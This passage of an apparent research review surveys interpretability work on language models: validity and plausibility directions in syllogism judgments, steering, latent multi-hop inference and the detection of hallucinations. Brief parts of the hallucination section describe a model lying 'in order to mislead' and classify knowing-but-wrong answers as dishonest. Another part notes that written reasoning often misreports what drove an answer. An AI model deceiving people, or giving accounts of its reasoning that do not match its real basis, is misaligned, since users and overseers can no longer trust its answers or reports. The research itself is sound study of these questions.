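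A very similar problem arose with entailment, the question of whether one statement follows from another. A difference-of-means direction from the final layer had an AUROC of 0.866 for the ordinary question but 0.504 for the negated one. When Jang and colleagues removed the expression subspace from the direction, the AUROC for the negated question rose to 0.827. On questions about whether an answer was correct, about half of the direction's squared length lay in that subspace. The problem arose even though they had sorted the states by the right answers, so sorting by the model's own answers could well make it worse.

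A general code for approval could account for much of the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. If half of each direction's squared length came from this shared code and the other halves were orthogonal, the cosine similarity would be √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, just below what Bertolazzi and colleagues found. This estimate is rough because the one-half share is taken from the figures above, which come from another task, and because the expression subspace has several dimensions, so the parts of the two directions inside it may not align. Removing the expression subspace from both directions and comparing them again would test this explanation.

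The interference appears mainly in late layers, which is also where Bertolazzi and colleagues could steer the model. At 50% depth, a direction for correctness did about equally well on the ordinary question (0.786) and the negated one (0.783). At 90% depth, the scores were 0.813 on the ordinary question and 0.632 on the negated one. Middle layers are therefore a better place to look for a judgment that is separate from how the model expresses it.

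### One concept or two

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate plausibility with validity, but the evidence suggests that the conflation is only partial. Among arguments with plausible conclusions, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 100% of the valid ones and 32.5% of the invalid ones. If it had only a concept of plausibility, it would accept valid and invalid arguments equally often when their conclusions were equally plausible. The directions for validity and plausibility also differ considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, which means that only 28% to 41% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

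*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) trained nonlinear probes on English syllogisms in which valid and invalid arguments had plausible conclusions equally often. The probes identified valid arguments with about 95% accuracy, even though validity could not be predicted from the plausibility of the conclusion. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced how models complete simple syllogisms and found a mechanism that suppresses the term shared by both premises. The models needed this mechanism even when the content was common knowledge.

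A weaker reading fits better: the model has separate information about validity and plausibility, but both affect the same late verdict. This would explain why a plausible conclusion acts like a lower threshold for judging an argument valid. It would also explain how step-by-step reasoning can reduce the bias without changing the directions, since written steps could strengthen the evidence about validity enough to outweigh plausibility. This reading still lacks a demonstration that a plausible conclusion moves the state along the plausibility direction while the model judges validity, and that cancelling this movement removes the bias.

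Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training data, but they did not test this. They reason that most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so the data contain few valid arguments for absurd conclusions.

### Steering against the content effect

If plausibility affects the verdict through the hidden states, changing those states might prevent this. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the mean hidden state during the plausibility task from the mean during the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the hidden states while the model judged syllogisms. Doing this at 67% depth in Qwen2.5-32B cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. The small gain in accuracy makes sense because the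 added vector is the same for every argument and carries no information about which ones are valid.

For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and reported accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The paper also gives 96.70% for step-by-step reasoning, so the post-intervention figure may be a copying error. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer in each model by how well the intervention worked there, so these results are a best case.

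In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes for validity and plausibility both worked best between 50% and 75% of the model's depth, so they steered there. Their steering direction was the mean hidden state before correct verdicts minus the mean before incorrect ones. They tried strengths from −3 to 3 on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the best result for five of these models. The table's content effect is in percentage points and also counts accuracy gaps between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, so the numbers are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

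| Model | Best strength | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.17% → 73.56% | 44.04 → 6.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.27% → 85.10% | 30.77 → 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.00% → 83.27% | 8.46 → 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.85% → 89.90% | 5.39 → 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.79% (no gain) | 17.50 (no gain) |

Oddly, two of the models improved when Valentino and colleagues used negative strengths, which pushed the models' states away from those that had led to correct verdicts. Negative strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. The direction therefore seems mainly to control how readily a model says "valid", and the best strength corrects a model's general bias towards one answer.

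A model with no such leaning has to be steered in different directions for different arguments. Valentino and colleagues compared each new state with stored states from labelled training arguments. If most of its nearest neighbours came from valid arguments, they steered towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04. This is good evidence that the states contain usable information about validity that the model's answers don't fully reflect, but weaker evidence that the steered model reasons better, because the comparison with labelled examples decides which way to steer.

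Maraia and colleagues had the largest gains. They paired ordinary syllogisms with abstract versions, such as "All A are B", and trained small networks to turn the hidden state of an ordinary syllogism into that of an abstract one with the same validity. While the language model ran, they blended the predicted state into the model's own state at several neighbouring layers. In Mistral-7B these layers were at 44% to 56% depth, so steering can work in the middle of a network. Their score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments whose validity and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. On balanced data, this gap equals the size of the content effect as Bertolazzi and colleagues define it. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. The small networks were trained only on English, but they also raised the score from 47.8 to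 85.6 in six other widely used languages.

Step-by-step reasoning helped much less here than in the experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, raising Mistral-7B's score only from 30.2 to 34.3. In one case, a model accepted the argument "All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. So no birds are cows." Its reasoning relied on the claim that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but isn't among the premises.

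Both kinds of steering can harm other abilities. Stronger versions of Maraia and colleagues' method reduced accuracy on factual questions more than on reasoning questions. In Valentino and colleagues' experiments, steering Gemma 2 9B along the direction that reduced its content effect also lowered its accuracy on ProntoQA, a set of longer deductive problems, from 62.2% to 52.2%.

Maraia and colleagues say their method makes models reason about structure instead of content. But after steering, all six models did better on ordinary English syllogisms than they had on the abstract ones, by 4% to 17%, which would not be expected if steering only made the states more abstract. The small networks were trained with the correct labels, and only on abstract examples that the model had judged correctly, so part of the verdict probably comes from them.

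## Inference steps carried out inside the layers

A model that judges an argument in one word has to do all its reasoning inside its layers before it produces that word. Some of that reasoning may consist of latent inference steps, which are intermediate conclusions that form in the hidden states and affect the answer but never appear in the text.

When asked for the capital of the state Dallas is in, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model from Anthropic, answers "Austin". If the model first works out that the state is Texas and then uses this to find the capital, Texas is a latent step. But the model may have memorized the whole answer, perhaps because its training data contained nearly the same sentence, in which case it doesn't use Texas as a step. A model can also write "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, so that the step becomes part of the text it reads as input.

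When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model inferred it or had stored it. Finding a representation of Texas in the hidden states doesn't show this either, since the word "Dallas" could activate that representation without the model using it. A better test is to replace the representation of Texas with that of another state and see whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

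### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a stand-in made of 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features promote one another and the output. The graph uses the attention patterns from the original run and includes error terms for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce.

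In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a shortcut to the answer.

The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the California features. When they activated those features in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

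The swap is strong evidence for a latent step. Neither California nor Sacramento was in the prompt, so the later layers must have combined California with the request for a capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, or how common such steps are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

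### Where the middle term appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) sought more systematic evidence in *Hopping Too Late* by building 82,020 two-hop queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped every query that a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is").

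They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that patches a state into a different prompt and lets the model continue. That prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder "x". The state from "Imagine" replaces the one at "x", and if the model then describes John Lennon, the state counts as encoding Lennon. The table gives the results for queries that the models answered correctly, with the average depth at which each name first appeared.

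| Model | Bridge found at the song title | Average depth | Answer found at the last word | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 28% | 73% | 51% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 19% | 71% | 42% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 28% | 74% | 42% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 34% | 86% | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 17% | 80% | 44% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 14% | 77% | 38% |

In every model, the bridge appears before the answer on average. Information also has to travel from the song title to the last word. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers, using attention knockout and two ways of looking for the bridge at the last word.

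Patchscopes, like an overly powerful probe, might itself retrieve the singer from a state that only identifies the song. Biran and colleagues also patched each state into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, which gave the method many chances to succeed. The depths in the table are therefore better evidence for the order of the two hops than for the exact layer where the model completes either one.

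### Why the second hop fails

Models often store both facts but fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues propose that the first hop sometimes finishes too late. Layers run in a fixed order, so if the model first identifies Lennon at layer 20, layer 10 cannot retrieve his wife's name, at this position or any later one. The second hop can then use only what the remaining layers have stored.

They tested this with back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer during a second run, so the model can apply its early layers again. On queries that a model had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts, back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and position.

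These figures are an upper limit, because a query counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes could be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and 11.9 in incorrect ones, which fits the hypothesis. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the incorrect cases.

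Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the failure by training an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts, which gave them full control over its training data. The data included each individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop of another combination in training. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed, however long it was trained.

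Single facts don't teach the upper layers to reason, because the lower layers already find the answer to a one-hop question and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 almost perfectly predicted the final state on single facts, but it did much worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with a second relation. The problem is therefore that the upper layers have never learned to use the second fact when its subject arrives as a hidden state instead of a word, which is more specific than a lack of time.

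Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two remedies that support this account. In one, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as pairs of hidden states, and performance on the failed questions improved substantially. In the other, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the model applied the same layers twice. This model answered all types of two-hop questions.

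Ordinary training may not produce much latent two-hop reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a simple question about a person's birth year, which they had to infer from someone else born in the same year. Most models did little better than guessing. Some ability appeared only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and most of it disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason not to generalise from queries selected because a model answered them correctly.

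### Longer chains and silent arithmetic

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that in longer chains the final answer often appears before an intermediate one, which should not happen if models always solved one hop after another. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question first appeared at 13% depth on average, at the last word, whereas the first bridge entity appeared at 18%, at the question's subject. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions.

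Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls several likely entities in parallel and later selects among them. An early answer could also be a guess based on the question's wording. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, so the model can favour a common one before working anything out. Liu and colleagues selected only cases in which the model knew each single fact, which doesn't rule out such guesses.

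Their interventions suggest that early guesses matter more in weaker models. In the older GPT-J-6B, disrupting early states at the last words lowered the probability of the right answer more than disrupting those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. The evidence fits a mixture of stepwise inference and shortcuts, as in the Dallas example.

Arithmetic provides another glimpse of intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer l, the researchers computed how a small change in the state would change the final-layer states at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

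J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

The lens multiplies a state by J(l) and then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. It is not trained to match the model's next-token prediction, as the tuned lens is. The researchers found that the tuned lens tends to miss intermediate results and show the output instead.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while mentally working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth, "seven" at a greater depth, and then the next piece of the copied word. Such unrelated content almost never appeared unless the model was told to think of something else. The order looks like a two-step calculation within a single token, but this example doesn't show that "seven" depended on "nine", because the model doesn't report the result. The researchers found broader causal evidence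 by suppressing the parts of the states that the lens can read. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning.

### A circuit for a small logic problem

*A Implies B* (2024) traces latent steps through individual attention heads. Its problems look like this:

- **Rules:** If A or B is true, so is C. If D is true, so is E.
- **Facts:** A and D are true, but B is false.
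- **Question:** Is C true?

After a few solved examples, the model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "A is true". Before it writes that first "A", it must find the rule about C, ignore the one about E, and check which of A and B is true.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, which wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the problems with "or". The researchers changed the question from C to E, so that the first letter of the proof should be D instead of A. They patched the output of one attention head at a time from the altered run into the original and measured how much this changed the output margin between the two letters. Four families of heads had large effects. The depths below are calculated assuming the model has 42 layers.

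| Family | Example's depth | What the example head does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 45% | At the question's variable, puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the matching rule |
| Rule moving | 55% | Carries information about the question and rule to the last token of the prompt |
| Fact processing | 62% | Puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence with the relevant fact |
| Decision | 71% | Puts about 80% of its attention on the letter that should start the proof |

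Attention weights only show which positions a head attends to, so the researchers also separately patched the heads' queries, keys and values (the transformed states that a head copies). In the rule-locating head, replacing the query had a large effect, which makes sense if the question determines what the head searches for. In the rule-moving head, only the values mattered. This head attends to the same position whatever the question is, but the information at that position changes with the question.

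Another test swapped the order of the two rules, which moved the rule about C but left the right answer unchanged. If the rule-locating heads find that rule by matching queries to keys, patching in keys from the reordered prompt should direct them to the wrong rule. The keys with the largest effects were the ones these heads use.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers let 13 heads work normally from the question onwards and fixed all other heads to their outputs from the altered run. This preserved 94% of the original output margin. The margin fell to −111% of its original value without the decision heads, −97% without the rule-locating heads, −40% without the rule-moving heads and 17% without the fact-processing heads. A negative margin means that the model favoured the answer to the other question.

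The circuit is good evidence for a sequence of distinct operations, but its intermediate results are mostly pointers, such as "this is the relevant rule", which are less like new conclusions than "Texas" is. The sufficiency test also covers only computation that changes with the question.

This limits the claim that the models are "lazy", meaning that they barely process the rules and facts until they reach the question. Changing the question can't test this claim, because all states before the question are identical in both runs. Swapping the truth values of the facts is a better test, and it again had its strongest effect through the fact-processing heads, as expected if the model waits for the question.

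Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar families of heads. In Gemma-2-27B, however, some fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. Gemma-2-27B also has heads that respond to whether a rule uses "and" or "or".

Three-layer transformers trained only on this task are almost perfectly accurate, but they divide the work less neatly, using the same components to process facts and write the proof. A linear probe can already read part of the answer after the second layer. High accuracy evidently doesn't require separate steps, and small models trained on one task may be poor guides to large ones. The same may be true of the eight-layer model that failed at second hops, although its failure resembles what Biran and colleagues found in pretrained models.

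### Models trained to reason in vectors

Some researchers train models to reason in latent steps instead of written ones. Normally, a model turns its final hidden state into a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in, sometimes after a learned transformation. It feeds back several of these states, called latent thoughts, before writing the answer.

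Coconut and CODI train models to reason in latent thoughts. Coconut starts training with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with latent thoughts. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts by learning from its own written solutions. Researchers had reported that Coconut's thoughts perform a breadth-first search, which considers all the options at one depth before going deeper, and that CODI's thoughts store intermediate results.

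Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested both claims with versions of GPT-2 small on two tasks, finding which of the candidate nodes can be reached in a graph and doing school arithmetic. Their most important control, Pause-as-Thought, went through the same staged training as Coconut but received fixed learned tokens in place of its own earlier states, so it could use the extra positions without feeding those states back in as input. A second control scrambled part of Coconut's training schedule.

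On the graph task, search is supposed to show up as probability increasingly concentrating on nodes that lead to the target. Coconut showed this pattern, but so did Pause-as-Thought. The pattern reversed in the model trained with the scrambled schedule, even though that model still fed its thoughts back. The pattern therefore depends more on the training schedule than on the feedback that supposedly carries out the search.

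Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens to look in hidden states for the intermediate results of written arithmetic solutions. These results appeared more often in Pause-as-Thought than in CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps far less closely as the solution went on, which is hard to reconcile with the thoughts serving as an orderly scratchpad.

They also removed the thoughts altogether when testing the trained models:

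| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, scrambled schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-Thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut did just as well on the graph task without the thoughts that researchers had interpreted as a search. Because a model might have another way to reach the answer when the thoughts are missing, Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from a normal run into a run on a different problem. On the graph task, this did not restore the normal run's answer at all. At least in this model and task, the search-like pattern does not have the causal role attributed to it.

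The arithmetic results are more favourable to latent reasoning. Removing the thoughts greatly reduced the performance of Coconut and CODI, and patching all the thoughts together restored much of the original behaviour. CODI's thoughts affect its answers, but the numbers that the logit lens finds in them don't explain how. The thoughts of the model with the scrambled schedule also strongly influenced its answers, but the model was more accurate without them.

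Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use latent thoughts to different degrees, even on graphs, because greatly amplifying certain directions in the thoughts could still change the answer there. This is weaker evidence than patching, since a thought that can change the answer when greatly altered may not influence it in normal operation.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a model with direct supervision of its latent states, and on two-hop questions the model did about as well as one that wrote out its reasoning. Similar performance doesn't show that the latent states carry the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two hops. To show that, someone would have to swap the states, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the representation of Texas.

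### Hidden states or written text

Researchers disagree about what drives a model's answer when it writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses. The latent view is that intermediate conclusions form mainly in hidden states and appear only partly in the text. The text view is that the answer depends mainly on the written steps themselves. The compute view is that the benefit comes from extra processing, whatever form it takes.

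Wang favours the latent view as a default. The strongest evidence is that probes can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant reasoning, and that steering a few features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Written explanations also often misreport what influenced the answer. The compute view has good evidence too, since meaningless filler tokens can preserve much of the benefit of written steps on some tasks, but it doesn't explain why particular hidden states matter so much. The text view is strongest when a system must follow the written steps, for example when a program executes them.

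Wang says that to weaken or overturn this default, repeated experiments with computation held equal would have to show either that editing the meaning of written steps changes answers more than comparable edits to hidden states do, or that extra computation alone produces the gains now credited to hidden states. A fair experiment needs a baseline, a meaningful edit to the text, another to the states, a matched control for each, and a condition that only adds computation.

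In Wang's experiments, the best approach depended on the task. Latent methods led by 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school maths problems. Written reasoning led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where the set-up required a written search plan, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder maths problems. Preserving the relevant hidden states while corrupting the text worked 4.9 points better than the reverse on the school maths problems, but 1.9 points worse on HotpotQA.

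These results support a mixed conclusion, but the margins are small and depend on how Wang converts different operations into a common unit. Assigning more units to an intervention on hidden states, for example, could change which result ranks first. The HotpotQA result also follows partly from the decision to make the written plan necessary.

The Dallas experiment shows that inference can happen without text, but it doesn't distinguish between Wang's hypotheses, because the model wrote no reasoning to compare with its hidden states. The results on Coconut weaken part of the case for the latent view. Wang cites Coconut's success on tasks that call for breadth-first exploration as evidence that latent reasoning is a working mechanism, but Coconut didn't need its latent thoughts on the graph task of Aswal and colleagues. The compute view doesn't explain that result either, since removing the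 thoughts also removed the extra computation. Coconut's training apparently taught it to solve these problems directly from the prompt.

The failures on two-hop questions suggest that written steps contribute to the computation as well as recording its results. Once a model writes "Texas", the word enters at the first layer, and every layer can use it to find the capital. If Texas is represented only in a hidden state halfway through the network, only the layers above can use it. Back-patching can also make it available to earlier layers, but it works only with the right choice of layers, whereas writing the word works reliably. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective at answering such questions. Each written step still comes from hidden states and affects the answer through them, so the text and the states are parts of the same computation. Wang's latent view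 is more convincing for inferences short enough to fit within the layers than for those where the model has to write down a result before it can use it.

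## Hallucination and the states it is confused with

A model's layers can infer a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. If a model were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its hidden states placed Dallas in Oklahoma, later layers would combine Oklahoma with the request for a capital and produce "Oklahoma City". That would be a hallucination, but the steps behind it would look much like those behind "Austin", so it is not obvious what a probe for hallucination could detect.

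Researchers disagree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to restrict the term to confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no doubt. "I'm not sure, but maybe Portland" would not count, because the reader can tell it may be wrong. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. If the labels combine the two, a probe can score well just by detecting that a model is about to express doubt. The detection methods that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors.

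Papers also differ on what an answer must be consistent with. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or a supplied document. An answer can meet one standard but not the other. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but ignores the passage. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) counts any statement not grounded in the model's knowledge as a hallucination, so even a correct guess can be one.

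### One question, five cases

TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, asks for the national animal of Greenland and expects "polar bear". A model's answer could arise in at least five ways (the document in the last row is invented):

| Case | Does the model have the fact? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error from ignorance | No | "Arctic fox" |
| Slip | Yes, and it answers correctly with other prompts | "Arctic fox" |
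| Lie | Yes | "Arctic fox", in order to mislead |
| Lucky guess | No | "Polar bear" |
| Unfaithful output | Either | "Polar bear", although the supplied document names the musk ox |

A wrong answer can come from ignorance, a slip or a lie, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone. A lie, unlike a slip, requires an aim to mislead. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from Evans and colleagues between non-truthful answers, which are false, and dishonest ones, which don't match what the model internally "believes". It counts every wrong answer a model gives when it has the right one as dishonest. That stretches the word, because many of these answers may be slips. To show that an answer was a lie, researchers would need evidence that it served a goal, for example that the model stopped giving it once it had nothing to gain from it.

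Slips, or wrong answers about facts a model knows, are common enough to study. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected six answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. When they changed the prompt to request factual and precise answers and included one solved example instead of three, the models got 4% to 12% of known facts wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, switched from the correct answer, "polar bear", to "Arctic fox". When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, the error rate on known facts was 11% to 24%.

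A further instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of these slips, but at most about 3% of the errors on unknown facts. Part of this gap comes from how the cases were selected, since a slip is by definition an error that another prompt avoids. The steering results in *HACK* are better evidence, because steering changes hidden states without supplying facts. Steering removed up to 22% of slips and less than 8% of errors on unknown facts.

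Hidden states also contain some information about the difference. In 2024 experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a linear classifier sorted states into correct answers, slips and errors from ignorance. It was 60% to 70% accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% accurate in the milder settings, compared with 33% for guessing.

Kim and colleagues instead start from a wrong answer and try different paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings. If any of them produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. This test can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. Suppose a question has ten equally plausible answers and a model guesses afresh for each of ten paraphrases. The chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, even though the model has no relevant knowledge.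 For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so some of these errors may be due to ignorance. A stricter rule, such as requiring the right answer most of the time, would exclude more guesses but also miss facts that a model can seldom retrieve.

### What a hallucination signal might track

Even with perfect labels, a probe that separates right from wrong answers could be detecting any of these properties:

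| Possible signal | What it reflects | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the answer matches the world | Nowhere |
| Confidence | How strongly the model favours one answer | A common misconception |
| Familiarity | How much the model has learned about the subject | A false claim about a celebrity |
| Recall | Whether the answer draws on stored associations | A wrong answer from a strong association |
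| Difficulty | How often models fail on such questions | A right answer to a hard question |

These properties usually occur together. A model's training data typically contains more about famous people, and the model recalls more about them, answers with more confidence and is right more often.

### Errors that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect recall. Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in a model's training data. This association helps the model answer many questions, but it can lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. This is an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated.

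To sort errors this way, they turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into incomplete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed them. The researchers then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

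P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is their average, and H is entropy. In bits, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no outcome in common. If all other tokens are treated as one outcome, lowering the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10% gives a divergence of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, while lowering that of "Portland" from 30% to 20% gives about 0.01.

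An error counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. Associated errors were concentrated among well-known subjects. In the group of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the group with the fewest, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%.

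The hidden states of associated errors resembled those of correct answers. At 78% depth, the last-token states of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each of these two groups, compared with 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information from the subject reaches the last token, its state mostly reflects what the sentence templates have in common.

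Detectors accordingly had far more trouble with associated errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers:

| Input to the detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
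| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA's unassociated errors, page views alone reach 0.87 and the best hidden-state probe scores only 0.06 higher, so most of the probe's score could come from familiarity. On associated errors, where popularity doesn't help, the probe still reaches 0.69. That is too low to rely on, but it suggests that the states contain something related to correctness besides familiarity. The last-token probe used only the last layer, so a middle layer might do better.

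Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

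### Is the sorting circular?

Cheang and colleagues labelled an error as associated when blocking attention from the subject had a large effect, so finding that this attention matters for associated errors adds nothing new. They acknowledge this, but reply that corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, which they consider independent validation.

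The reply is only partly convincing. The subject's hidden states can influence the next token only through attention, so if blocking that attention has a large effect, corrupting those states probably will too. The results for popularity, detection and refusal are more informative because the definition does not guarantee them. The comparison is still uneven because every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while the correct answers include all levels of dependence. Some may be lucky guesses based more on the rest of the sentence than on the subject. Sorting correct answers by the same threshold would be fairer.

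Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, where they set the strength of the association themselves. They invented 20,000 people and trained small GPT-2-style models on texts about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as their birth city, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, hallucination detectors, including linear probes, got much worse. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, did no better.

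However, when ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so refusing to guess is not clearly the better policy. Still, the pattern also appeared with real questions. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection became harder as the things named in the question and the answer shared more Wikipedia articles. When they shared the largest number of articles, most detectors were barely better than chance.

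### Two pathways to a verdict

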